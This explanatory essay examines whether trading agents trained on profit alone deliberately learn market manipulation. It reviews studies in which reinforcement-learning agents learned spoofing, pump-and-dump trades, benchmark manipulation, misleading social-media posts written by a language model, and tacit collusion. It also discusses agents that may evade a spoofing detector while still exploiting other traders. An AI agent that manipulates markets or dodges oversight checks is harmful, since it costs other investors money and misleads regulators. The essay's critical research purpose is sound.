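# Harmful strategies learned by reward-optimising agents, and whether they are deliberate

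## Reward-optimising agents and three senses of "deliberate"

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a rule that scores a program's results with a number, called the reward, instead of specifying what the program should do in each situation. The program acts many thousands of times, while a training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For a trading program, the reward is usually profit. Such a program can learn strategies that harm other people, even if nobody asked for them, such as placing misleading orders that move a price, keeping prices higher than competition would allow, or selling in a way that makes a falling market fall faster. It is harder to determine whether anyone, or anything, did this deliberately, but the question matters in practice because some of the offences concerned require intent.

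### Flo

Jonathan Hall (2024) imagined two future trading networks in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the market price differs. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do, regardless of what the asset is worth. It works out who has to sell, who is close to a loss limit, and how a trend-following fund will react to a price drop. Flo trains in a market full of other agents, and its reward is profit.

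Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val, but Flo can profit from them, so Hall asked why Flo would not try to make them more likely or larger. Suppose bad news has taken a share from 100 to 97, and a large fund must sell everything if the price touches 95. A trader who sells borrowed shares at 97 and 96 helps push the price to 95. The fund then sells, the price drops to 90, and the trader buys the shares back at that price. Hall suggested that, at the extreme, Flo might learn that unstable markets offer its best chance of outsized profit, and so amplify any shock. This tendency could stay hidden on normal days. Hall said explicitly that he was describing a possible future, not something he had seen in the market.

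His committee discussed this worry in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025. It wrote that models might learn that stress events are profitable and "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". It added that manipulation and other adverse behaviour might emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness. Because the first remark is about the model and the second is about the manager, a reader who confuses them could conclude that somebody intended a crash, or that nobody did, when the remarks establish neither.

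### Orders, false orders and collusion

Most large exchanges run on an order book, an electronic list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The exchange processes each order the moment it arrives, matching it with the best-priced offer first and, among equal prices, the earliest. Traders watch the list for signs of demand, and they may cancel their own orders before somebody trades against them.

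Spoofing exploits both facts. A spoofer places orders that she intends to cancel before they execute, to create an appearance of demand or supply. In the standard case, described in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, an algorithm with an asset to sell first submits buy orders, other traders respond by buying, and the algorithm sells at a higher price. In collusion, the other recurring example, competitors keep profits above the competitive level. Collusion can be tacit, with no agreement or communication. According to the AFM, an algorithm may learn that rivals respond to its price cuts by cutting their own prices, and so stop making them.

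### How a reward becomes a strategy

Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A good policy collects a large total reward over time. This total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward can arrive after the action that earned it, so an order that earns nothing by itself can still become a habit.

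Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, shows how. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s. After each step, having received reward r and reached a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the term with "max" is the best estimate available in the new situation. Suppose an agent has 100 shares to sell. If it sells at once, it gets the ordinary price, which counts as a reward of 0. If it first places a large buy order, it earns nothing from that step, but other traders raise their bids. It can then sell the same shares for 2 dollars more and cancel the buy order. Suppose also that every estimate starts at 0, α is one half and γ is 1. In the first round, the sale at the raised price earns 2, so the estimate for that sale rises to 1,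 while the estimate for the buy order stays at 0. The estimate for the buy order rises to 0.5 in the second round and 1 in the third, and it keeps rising towards 2. The estimate for selling at once stays at 0. The agent has learned to spoof, at least in its outward behaviour, but its table contains no entry about other traders, what they believed, or why the price moved.

This is a reactive agent. It looks up which action has led to reward. A planning agent also has a model that predicts what will follow from an action. It would use the model to predict that the large buy order will lead to higher bids and a better sale, and choose the order for that reason. The two agents might send identical orders for months, but they would behave differently if the market changed, say because other traders began to ignore large orders. The planning agent could stop placing the order as soon as its model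 reflected the change, whereas the reactive agent would have to make enough unprofitable attempts to lower its old estimate.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. When there are too many situations for a table, developers use a neural network (a deep Q-network) to produce the estimates. Other methods adjust the policy directly and keep no such estimates of individual actions. A large network trained on reward alone might learn to compute something like a prediction internally. Hall described Flo as modelling the behaviour of other agents, which suggests planning, but the thought experiment does not require it.

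### What "deliberate" runs together

A person who does harm deliberately, in the ordinary sense, usually aims at the harm, either for its own sake or as a means, foresees it, and chooses it after weighing reasons. We use one word for all three because they so often occur together, but any of them can be missing. Pension fund managers who have to sell a large holding by Friday foresee that the sale will push the price down, but would much rather it didn't. A man who hits someone in a flash of temper aims to hurt but doesn't weigh reasons. A board can deliberate for months over a decision without any member foreseeing its worst consequence.

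Flo's behaviour may be deliberate in one of these senses but not another. Its reward counts profit, so a crash has no value to Flo in itself. But if Flo profits by pushing the price down, the fall looks more like a means than a side effect, which is a reason to say that Flo aimed at it. Foresight requires an ability to predict, which a planning Flo has and the table of estimates above lacks. Even a planning Flo might predict a price of 90 without representing anybody's loss as a loss. Comparing two expected profits is weighing reasons only in a thin sense, since the comparison leaves out the harm to others. Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so the question of whether they weigh reasons is much more substantial.

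It also matters whose state of mind "deliberate" describes. A developer chose the agent's reward and training market, and a firm decided to let it trade. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, calls for every market-facing agent to have both an owner of the code and a "business owner" who oversees its use and risk. These people can know very different things. The developer may never have thought of spoofing, or she may have seen the cancelled orders in the test logs and kept quiet, or reported them to a manager who went live anyway. Someone might even choose a reward based only on profit in the hope that the agent will find a lucrative strategy that nobody would want to request in writing. The agent's orders could be the same in each case. Criminal law distinguishes grades of intent and knowledge, known as mens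 rea, and applying them requires deciding whose state of mind to examine.

### Faults and programmed manipulation

Two more familiar kinds of failure look similar from outside. One is an ordinary software failure, such as the one at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. In the last days of July, Knight installed new order-routing code on its servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. On 1 August the new orders triggered a long-disused routine on that server, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight acquired enormous positions that it did not want, and it lost more than 460 million dollars, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The program's behaviour was ruinous for its owner, but nobody had intended it and no learning process had produced it.

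By contrast, a learned harmful strategy makes money, so training strengthens it and it looks like good performance in the firm's accounts. Hall distinguished model failure, where a model does not do what its makers asked, from misspecification, where what they asked for turns out to have been a mistake. Flo is a case of misspecification, but the mistake is clear only from the public's point of view. The firm wanted profit and has it, and may see no mistake until a regulator intervenes. Owners have much less reason to investigate the source of a profit than a fault like Knight's.

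The opposite case is manipulation that a human designed. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used software that placed large orders on one side of the order book and cancelled them within fractions of a second, once small orders on the other side had filled. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", and a jury in Chicago convicted Coscia in 2015. Although the software ran automatically, the aim was clearly Coscia's, because he had planned the strategy before it was coded.

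A human can also reward manipulation directly and leave the details to training. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) built three types of reinforcement-learning trader, an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower, and defined each type by its reward function. In a pilot on hourly cryptocurrency data, the manipulators produced the fewest episodes of market stress, but the most persistent ones. These results help show how a manipulating agent affects a market, but they cannot show whether an agent rewarded only for profit would become a manipulator.

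A learning agent can also harm a market by mistake. In a hypothetical case from the FMSB, market-making agents learn from their own results. One agent treats short-term price movements as signals without recognising that its own trading is causing them, so it trades faster and pushes the price further. The market suffers much as it would from Flo, but the agent has made an error about cause and effect and has not learned to link the disturbance with a profit. In the same case, the FMSB allows that an agent trained to maximise execution quality may discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders helps its other orders to fill. That agent, like Flo, would have learned a harmful strategy that works. Amplifying a price movement is little evidence of such a strategy on its own. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts that high-frequency traders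 did not trigger the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 but made it worse as willing buyers and sellers disappeared, which can be explained without an agent like Flo.

### Learning agents in markets today

Learning software is common in trading, but it rarely trades autonomously. The FMSB's members mostly use AI in small modules that forecast prices and volumes or measure liquidity, inside larger systems that humans supervise. In another of the FMSB's illustrative cases, reinforcement learning is used closer to the market, to optimise the execution of orders and adjust the prices that a dealer shows to clients. Controls outside the AI check each order against limits on price, order size and position before it goes out. Such limits would have helped greatly against a failure like Knight's runaway server. They do less against spoofing, because each order in the pattern may be permissible on its own,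 so the FMSB asks for separate controls that detect prohibited patterns of behaviour.

Supervisors give a similar account to the industry body, which has some interest in presenting a calm picture. The AFM found in April 2026 that firms may use self-learning algorithms for signals and execution, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread". In a letter that month, the Bank of England judged that firms had not adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but warned that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June, said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her source is the FMSB review, so the speech and the review should count as one piece of evidence. In November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long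 way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported much the same expectation from human traders, whose jobs are at stake.

Private investors have moved faster. According to the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, some now let agents built on language models such as Claude trade real money from a laptop. The US chief executive of Moomoo, a trading platform that opened to such agents in April 2026, estimated that they could account for about 20% of its volume by the end of the year, though this is a forecast from someone selling the service. These agents are also built differently from Flo. They carry out strategies that their owners describe in written prompts, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone trained them on trading profit.

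Most of the evidence on learned manipulation and collusion comes from simulated markets, where the other traders respond as the researcher built them to. If they fall for false orders more readily than real traders would, spoofing will be more profitable in the simulation than on an exchange. Simulations also can't show how often learned strategies of this kind have already operated in real markets. But they are better than real exchanges for studying what an agent was aiming at, because the researcher knows exactly what the reward was, can inspect the policy, and can run the same agent again in a market where the strategy no longer works.

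## Market manipulation learned from profit alone

An agent rewarded only for profit will learn to manipulate a market if manipulation earns more on average than the honest alternatives and the agent tries it often enough to discover this.

### A spoofing agent in numbers

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares that trade at £10.00. If it sells them honestly, it gains £0 relative to that price. It can also spoof, using a large buy order to raise the price before it sells. With probability 0.8 this works: the price rises to £10.05 and the agent gains 1,000 × £0.05 = £50. With probability 0.2, somebody sells into the large order before the agent can cancel it, and the agent loses £100 getting rid of shares it never wanted. The expected gain from spoofing is therefore

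0.8 × £50 − 0.2 × £100 = £20.

The agent does not have these probabilities, only the results of its own attempts. If we treat the whole manoeuvre as one action, there are no later rewards to count, and the Q-learning rule reduces to

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

With α = 0.1, each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result. Suppose the estimates for spoofing and honest selling both start at 0. If the first attempt at spoofing succeeds, its estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (50 − 0) = 5. If the order fills on the second attempt, the estimate drops to 5 + 0.1 × (−100 − 5) = −5.5.

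An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would now sell honestly forever, because it would never try spoofing again and so could not correct the estimate of −5.5. Developers avoid this by making agents explore, for example by having them pick an action at random in a small share of rounds. Eventually the agent spoofs again, and a single success raises the estimate from −5.5 to 0.05. Spoofing now has the higher estimate, so the agent chooses it in most rounds and the estimate improves quickly.

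On average, an attempt changes the estimate by 0.1 × (20 − Q), so the estimate tends to rise when it is below 20 and fall when it is above. Because each result is either 50 or −100, the estimate never settles but fluctuates around 20, typically by about 14 in either direction. Two filled orders in a row lower the estimate from 20 to −2.8, and the agent then returns to honest selling until exploration leads it back to spoofing.

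This result depends on how often the false order works. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain is 150p − 100, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. If the other traders became warier and the false order worked six times in ten, spoofing would lose an average of £10 per attempt, and the same learning rule would lead the agent to sell honestly.

### Learning to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, ran an experiment similar to this example on a simulated stock exchange with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed random orders around a private valuation, and another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own valuation. The last ten were high-frequency traders, which read the order book to predict short-term price moves, so a false order could mislead them.

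The learning agent used Q-learning and represented the market as a handful of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, had open orders or could sell at its target profit. It had six actions: buy at the going price, place a buy order slightly below the going price, cancel and replace that order, cancel everything, sell, or do nothing. Only certain sequences of these actions look like spoofing. The agent's reward was the dollar profit or loss on each closed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Its learning rate fell as it repeated an action, but never below 0.1, the value in the example above.

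To recognise those sequences, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand, ran many variants of it in the market, and trained a neural network to distinguish its orders from those of other traders. The network scores a trader's last twenty order messages between 0 and 1. On test examples, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 sequences that were not spoofing.

The baseline agent could buy immediately, sell or do nothing, but could not place and cancel waiting orders. It learned to make about $405 a day, with a detector score of almost zero. With all six actions, the agent made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size Byrd set for its waiting orders. Its average detector score was 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing strategy that Byrd had written for the same actions. Most of the money came from the high-frequency traders. The agent also had rare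 but catastrophic losses. Byrd suspected that these happened when its false orders filled by accident, like the £100 loss in the example.

Byrd then tried to train the habit away. One method corrected the reward for closing a profitable position:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where Θ is the detector's score. In the invented example, a score of 0.9 would turn the £50 gain into 5 but leave the £100 loss unchanged, so the expected reward for spoofing would fall from 20 to −16. The other method left the reward alone. Before each choice, it checked how the detector would score the agent's recent history with each possible action added, and made the suspicious actions less likely.

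| Agent | Detector score | Agent's average daily profit | High-frequency traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All six actions, no correction | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Corrected reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Each correction reduced the agent's profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concluded that the corrected agents had stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but defined "spoofing" as behaviour that the detector scores highly. The profits give some reason to doubt that conclusion. Compared with the agent that could not spoof, the corrected agents still earned about fifty times as much, and the high-frequency traders still lost around $85,000 a day instead of less than $2,000. The corrected agents were evidently still exploiting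 traders who read the order book. They may have found a legitimate way to do so, or a form of spoofing unlike the hand-written program that Byrd had used to train the detector. Byrd acknowledged that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

### Moving the price with real trades

Spoofing depends on false orders, but an agent can also move a price by actually buying and selling. Two years before Byrd's spoofing study, Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, obtained a manipulative strategy of this kind with a simpler method, a genetic algorithm, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The program ran every list through a simulated market and scored it by profit. It kept the best 400 of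 10,000 lists, altered the others by recombining successful lists and making random changes, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million market runs.

The winning list bought heavily at the start, which pushed up the price. It then bought much less while the price kept climbing, and finally sold at the higher price. This is a "pump and dump" carried out by trading alone. The price kept climbing because Mizuta had programmed the 900 other investors so that most of them mainly followed the recent price trend. Each investor formed a forecast from the share's underlying value, the trend and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight on the trend at random between 0 and 100, and the other two weights between 0 and 1.

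Mizuta repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the agent's trades. Firms do something similar when they backtest a strategy, which means estimating what it would have earned on historical prices. In the best list, the agent now bought shares that were cheap relative to their underlying value, and manipulation was not possible. This suggests that training only on recorded prices prevents an agent from learning that its own trades move the market, though an agent that keeps learning after its launch could still find out. Mizuta ran the whole experiment once, against a single set of investors whose behaviour was the same in every run unless the agent's trades changed it. The result shows that a search for profit can arrive at manipulation, but not how often it would.

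An agent can profit without trend-followers if it gains directly from a change in the price. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman studied this in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*. Their agent traded in an order book and also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by volume. Suppose other traders exchange 900 shares at £10.00, and the agent buys 100 at £10.20. The benchmark is then (900 × 10.00 + 100 × 10.20) ÷ 1,000 = £10.02. The agent has overpaid by £20, but if its contract pays it the benchmark price on 10,000 shares, the contract is now worth £200 more.

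The experiments produced this behaviour in a market where the other participants had private reasons to trade, sometimes alongside a market maker. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, reports that the agents' only objective was profit, and that they learned to trade heavily and at a loss because their gain on the contract exceeded that loss. The researchers trained agents using either a deep Q-network, which chooses from a fixed set of actions, or deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can choose any quantity within a range. Rauterberg calls the two results distinct "proofs" that such strategies can develop without human design. The results come from different learning methods, but both depend on the same simulated market.

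Most of the losses fell outside that market. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) found that the traders' combined surplus from trading decreased, but their total surplus rose once the manipulator's gain on the benchmark was included. Third parties with opposing positions in the benchmark paid for that gain. Rauterberg points out that the other traders benefit from the manipulator's bad trades, so they have no incentive to report the manipulation unless they also hold contracts tied to the benchmark.

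These early studies showed that agents can learn to manipulate a market. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) examines how much experience an agent needs to find a manipulation, and whether a conventional method would find it sooner. Its market has no other traders, and a formula sets the price. Apart from random noise, a trade of size v moves the price permanently by θ|v|^δ, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. θ is a small constant and δ is 0.1, so a trade's size hardly affects how far the price moves. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 20θ, whereas a single sale of twenty units lowers it by only about 1.35θ. A trader can therefore push the price up in small steps and then sell everything at once. A separate trading cost, which grows with the square of each trade's size, keeps the profitable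 quantities small.

The agent learned by DDPG over 500 practice episodes. In each it had 21 steps in which to buy or sell up to 15 units at a time, and it had to finish with no holding. It observed only the step, its holding and the price. The conventional method had the correct formula from the start, but had to estimate the constants from simulated trades before it could calculate the best strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested both on 1,000 new episodes at each of three levels of volatility:

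- At the middle level, the agent made an average of 0.0005 units of money per episode, which was small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The conventional method lost about 0.26 when it had 500 sets of trades to learn from, and roughly broke even with 5,000.
- At the lowest level, the agent again made 0.0005. The conventional method made 0.0013 with 5,000 sets of trades, but still lost money with 500.
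- At the highest level, no method made a detectable profit. This was the level that the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's share price in 2018, so it is also the most realistic of the three.

The agent's profits on the test episodes are real within the model, but the reward formula makes them weaker evidence than they first appear that the agent learned its strategy by pursuing profit. As printed, the reward at each step is S·v − κv², where S is the price, v is the quantity bought and κ sets the size of the cost κv². The S·v term credits the agent with money when it buys, although buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues themselves explain the agent's habit of buying for twenty steps by this term, and when they reversed its sign, the agent sold first instead. An agent that chased only the immediate reward, and had to close its position at the last step, would also trade in one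 direction and then reverse, and in this market that pattern can be profitable in either direction.

### Posts instead of orders

Other traders also respond to what they read, and a more recent experiment gave an agent some control over that. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), the agent's policy produced two numbers at each step. The first was the number of shares to buy or sell, and the second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a social media post about the share. Byrd translated the second number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, which wrote the post in the voice of an opinionated stock analyst. The reward was the percentage change in the value of the agent's portfolio, with no term for the posts.

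The market replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days of trading in eight companies' shares and one fund. Byrd added a second agent for the first to influence. About once a minute, this follower read a sample of posts, used another language model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. It could not learn to distrust the posts. The feed also contained synthetic posts based on the historical orders, so the first agent's posts were not the only ones the follower could read.

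Byrd ran 180 trials in which the first agent could not post and 180 in which it could, with both agents in the market each time. When the first agent could post, its average daily profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it earned more in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that it had learned to use its posts to make the follower trade in a direction that benefited the first agent.

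That explanation is open to doubt. The follower's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20 a day, so its losses cannot account for most of the agent's additional $270. Part of that gain could have come from trading against the replayed orders, which cannot adapt to what the agents do. Part could be chance, because profits had a standard deviation of more than $1,300 in seven of the nine securities, and Byrd reports no significance test for the improvement. The study also does not show how the tone of the posts related to the agent's trades, which would have been more direct evidence of manipulation.

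Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. When Byrd had earlier tested the agent alone on data from later in the day, it made an average of only about $20. I therefore treat the 50% as preliminary. Unlike the older experiments, this one gives a trading agent a way to influence others in ordinary language, even though its own policy handles only numbers. The language model that wrote the posts had no information about the agent's holdings.

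### Did the simulations put the manipulation there?

Each of these markets allowed a profitable manipulation before any agent started learning, and the researcher had usually made sure of it. Byrd ran the hand-written spoofer first to establish that spoofing was possible and profitable. For the social media study, Byrd wrote that "there must be an agent capable of being manipulated", and built one. Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that their price formula allowed manipulation. Mizuta filled the market with trend-followers. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had already shown, using only simple non-learning strategies, that benchmark manipulation could be profitable. One could reasonably object that the agents only found manipulations the researchers had built into the markets.

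This objection is right about the size of the effects. If Byrd had included fewer traders who read the order book, or Mizuta had given the trend a smaller weight, manipulation would have earned less and might not have been the best strategy. The profits in these studies therefore don't predict what an agent would earn on a real exchange. We also can't estimate from these studies how likely a commercial trading agent is to learn manipulation, because none of them sampled from the range of markets and rewards that firms use.

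The researchers gave their programs an opportunity to manipulate the market, but for the most part did not give them the strategy. Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang did supply the strategy in a 2016 study. They defined certain actions as honest and others as manipulative, including spoofing, and used reinforcement learning to determine when each was worth taking. As Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, the model assumed the mechanism of manipulation and did not learn it. By contrast, Mizuta's program could only buy, sell or wait, and the search determined the sequence. Byrd's spoofing agent is an intermediate case, because placing and cancelling orders is normal, but Byrd chose the size of the waiting orders and included an action that kept refreshing them.

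The manipulation in Mizuta's study disappeared when prices stopped responding to trades, and the spoofing disappeared when Byrd took away the ability to place and cancel waiting orders. These comparison runs identify which features of the market's design matter, so we can ask whether real markets have them. Tsaknaki and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning doesn't create manipulation where none exists, but can find an opportunity that the market already offers.

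Real markets fairly clearly have some of these features. Exchanges let traders cancel orders, and traders study the order book. Before Byrd's study, Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* had modelled the effect of spoofing on traders who study the book, alongside others who ignore it. Byrd cites research using Korea Exchange data that found widespread spoofing aimed at manipulating prices. Traders would be unlikely to keep spoofing if it never worked.

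The objection that the other traders were too gullible applies least to the benchmark experiments, because the manipulator's own trades enter the average directly and it doesn't have to mislead anybody. Real benchmarks use the same volume-weighted calculation, and Rauterberg says that contracts worth trillions of dollars depend on benchmarks based on market transactions. It is still uncertain how much it would cost an agent to move such an average in a busy market. The price formula in the 2026 study is harder to defend. Research on individual trades finds that a trade's effect on the price grows less than proportionally with its size, but the formula's exponent of 0.1 is close to zero, at which size would make no difference. As the exponent rises towards 1, the best manipulation builds up a smaller position.

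I think the most serious gap is that the victims mostly do not learn. The high-frequency traders in Byrd's market kept reading the order book the same way however much money they lost, and the follower kept trusting its feed. In the invented example, traders who learned to ignore suspicious orders could make spoofing unprofitable just by pushing its success rate below two-thirds. The 2019 benchmark study partly addressed this by comparing markets in equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing strategy alone. For the social media experiment, Byrd proposed replacing the follower with a second learning agent and looking for the level of manipulation at which it starts to ignore its feed. This would show whether the manipulation lasts once its victims can respond, but agents that learn from each other may end up colluding instead of competing.

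## Collusion without agreement

Collusion in competition law usually requires an agreement, but economists define it by the behaviour that keeps prices high, so the term can also apply to learning agents that never communicate.

Suppose two petrol stations both charge a high price, and each could take customers from the other by charging slightly less. If they are colluding, neither does, because the other would respond with a price war that cost more than the cut had earned. Both would then raise their prices again and go back to sharing the high profits. Prices can also stay high without that threat, for example because neither station has tried a lower price for long enough to see that it is more profitable. In that case, a station that cut its price would make more money. Drivers pay the same in both cases, so the price alone is not enough to tell whether the stations are colluding in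 this strict sense.

Economists call the price war "punishment". When applied to learning agents, the word describes only a pattern of behaviour in which one agent cuts its price after the other does, and the first cut ends up unprofitable.

### Learning to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that Q-learning agents can learn to collude from profit alone. Two agents each set the price of one product, choosing from 15 possible prices, and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Each agent's table of estimated values had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The agents took about a million periods to settle, and by then they were charging well above the competitive price.

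A version with only two prices shows how this can happen. Each firm has a cost of 1 per unit and charges either 1.92, roughly the monopoly price, or 1.47, roughly the competitive price. Under the demand formula from the 2020 study, with profits multiplied by 100, each firm earns about 34 per period if both prices are high and 22 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 37 and the other earns 12. γ is 0.95, and each agent remembers only whether both prices were high in the last period. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) proposed the steps below for trading agents, and they are applied here to prices.

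1. Early in training, both agents explore, so each faces a rival that sets prices at random. The low price earns (37 + 22) ÷ 2 = 29.5 on average and the high price earns (34 + 12) ÷ 2 = 23. Both agents learn to prefer the low price, whatever happened in the previous period. Once later rewards are included, the estimates are about 590 for the low price and 584 for the high price.
2. As exploration fades, both agents usually charge the low price and earn 22. Their estimates for periods that follow a low price sink towards 22 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 440.
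3. Occasionally, both prices happen to be high. Each agent then undercuts in the next period, because its estimate for doing so is still near 590. But undercutting leads back to the low-price periods, which now have a much lower estimated value, so each attempt reduces the estimate for undercutting. The estimate for keeping the price high stays near 584, because the agent has not been taking that action. Eventually undercutting has the lower estimate, and the agent keeps its price high instead.

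If both agents switch at about the same time, each earns 34 per period, and the estimate for keeping the price high rises towards 34 ÷ 0.05 = 680. Undercutting would be worth only 37 + 0.95 × 440 = 455. Both agents now charge the high price after a high-price period and the low price after a low-price period, which is a punishment strategy. If only one agent switches, it earns 12 and its estimate falls again, so the process can fail.

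In this two-price version, a price war would continue until a random action ended it. The agents in the 2020 study could choose from more prices and learned a milder pattern, in which they punished for a limited period and then gradually returned to high prices.

Calvano and colleagues found the punishment by forcing an agent to cheat. Once training was over, they made one agent cut its price for a single period, then let both agents follow their learned policies again. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated this test. In the period after the forced cut, the rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the cheating agent lost money overall. These agents had a profit index of 0.86, where the index is

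(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit),

so 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

The size of the response matters because a firm that only maximises its current profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does. Tran and Yu calculated that in this market such a firm would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, far less than a response of 130%.

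### Traders who cannot see each other's orders

Sellers can usually see each other's prices, but traders on an exchange often can't tell who placed an order, which makes it harder to notice that a rival has stopped colluding. Dou and colleagues built a market to test whether learning agents could collude anyway.

In each period, traders buy and sell an asset whose value only the speculators know. The main experiments have two speculators, each a Q-learning agent that chooses how much to buy or sell. Noise traders add a random order. Investors whom Dou and colleagues call "information-insensitive" ignore news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed what, and sets the price. It tries to hold little inventory while keeping the price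 close to the asset's value, which it estimates from past data. A speculator's reward is (v − p)x, where v is the value, p is the price and x is the quantity bought.

Suppose the average value is £100, the current value is £106, and each share the speculators buy raises the price by 1p. If they compete, each buys 200 shares, the price rises to £104, and each earns 200 × £2 = £400. In a cartel, each would buy only 150, the price would be £103, and each would earn £450. But a speculator who expected the other to buy 150 could buy 225 instead. The price would then be £103.75, and the cheat would earn about £506 while the other earned about £338. Cheating therefore gains about £56 in one period, but each later period of competitive trading costs the cheat £50, so two such periods would be enough to deter it.

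The speculators' only evidence of cheating is the previous period's price, which they can compare with that period's value. In the example, a price of £103.75 suggests that somebody bought more than the cartel quantity, but a random order for 75 shares would have produced the same price.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each setting. With small noise trades and many contrarian investors, the average profit index was about 0.75. The agents earned only about 10% more than the competitive profit, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn an eighth more, as in the example. The agents had learned a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously while the previous price was close to what cautious trading would produce, and aggressively after it had moved too far from that level.

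Three experiments support this interpretation. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a period, it immediately earned more, but both speculators traded aggressively in the next period and both lost. The researchers then tested unexpected noise trades. A tiny one had no effect on average, but trades of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a speculator's usual order all led to similarly aggressive trading, as one would expect from a threshold. Finally, when the agents could no longer observe the previous price, the profit index dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that the high profits depended on monitoring the price.

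### The same profit from a learning error

When noise trades are large, speculators cannot use the price to detect a cheat. Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational speculators could not then sustain collusion with a price trigger. The same is true at any noise level if there are few contrarian investors, because the market maker then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from orders. Speculators have to trade cautiously to protect their information, so the price reflects mostly noise. The learning agents earned more than competitive profits in these markets too.

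The cause is similar to the spoofing agent's problem after its second attempt, when one bad result left an estimate of −5.5 that only exploration could correct. An aggressive order exposes a speculator to large losses if the noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. After such a loss, the agent's estimate for that order drops sharply and it stops placing the order, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result has a less lasting effect because the agent repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Over time, the agents abandon aggressive orders that would have been profitable on average, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning". Because both agents make the same mistake, neither competes hard, and both benefit.

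When the researchers forced a speculator to trade aggressively in the noisy market, it gained and the rival lost, as before. But when the speculator returned to its usual order in the next period, the rival did not react. Changing how much the agents valued future profits also had little effect, although it had a large effect when noise was low. The learning rate α did matter. A higher rate, which gives more weight to recent bad luck, increased the agents' profits, while a rate very close to zero removed most of the advantage.

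The average profits per period in the market with many contrarian investors were nearly identical across levels of noise, though different people paid for them:

| Standard deviation of noise trades | Each speculator | Contrarian investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (price trigger) | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 (over-pruning) | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 (over-pruning) | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

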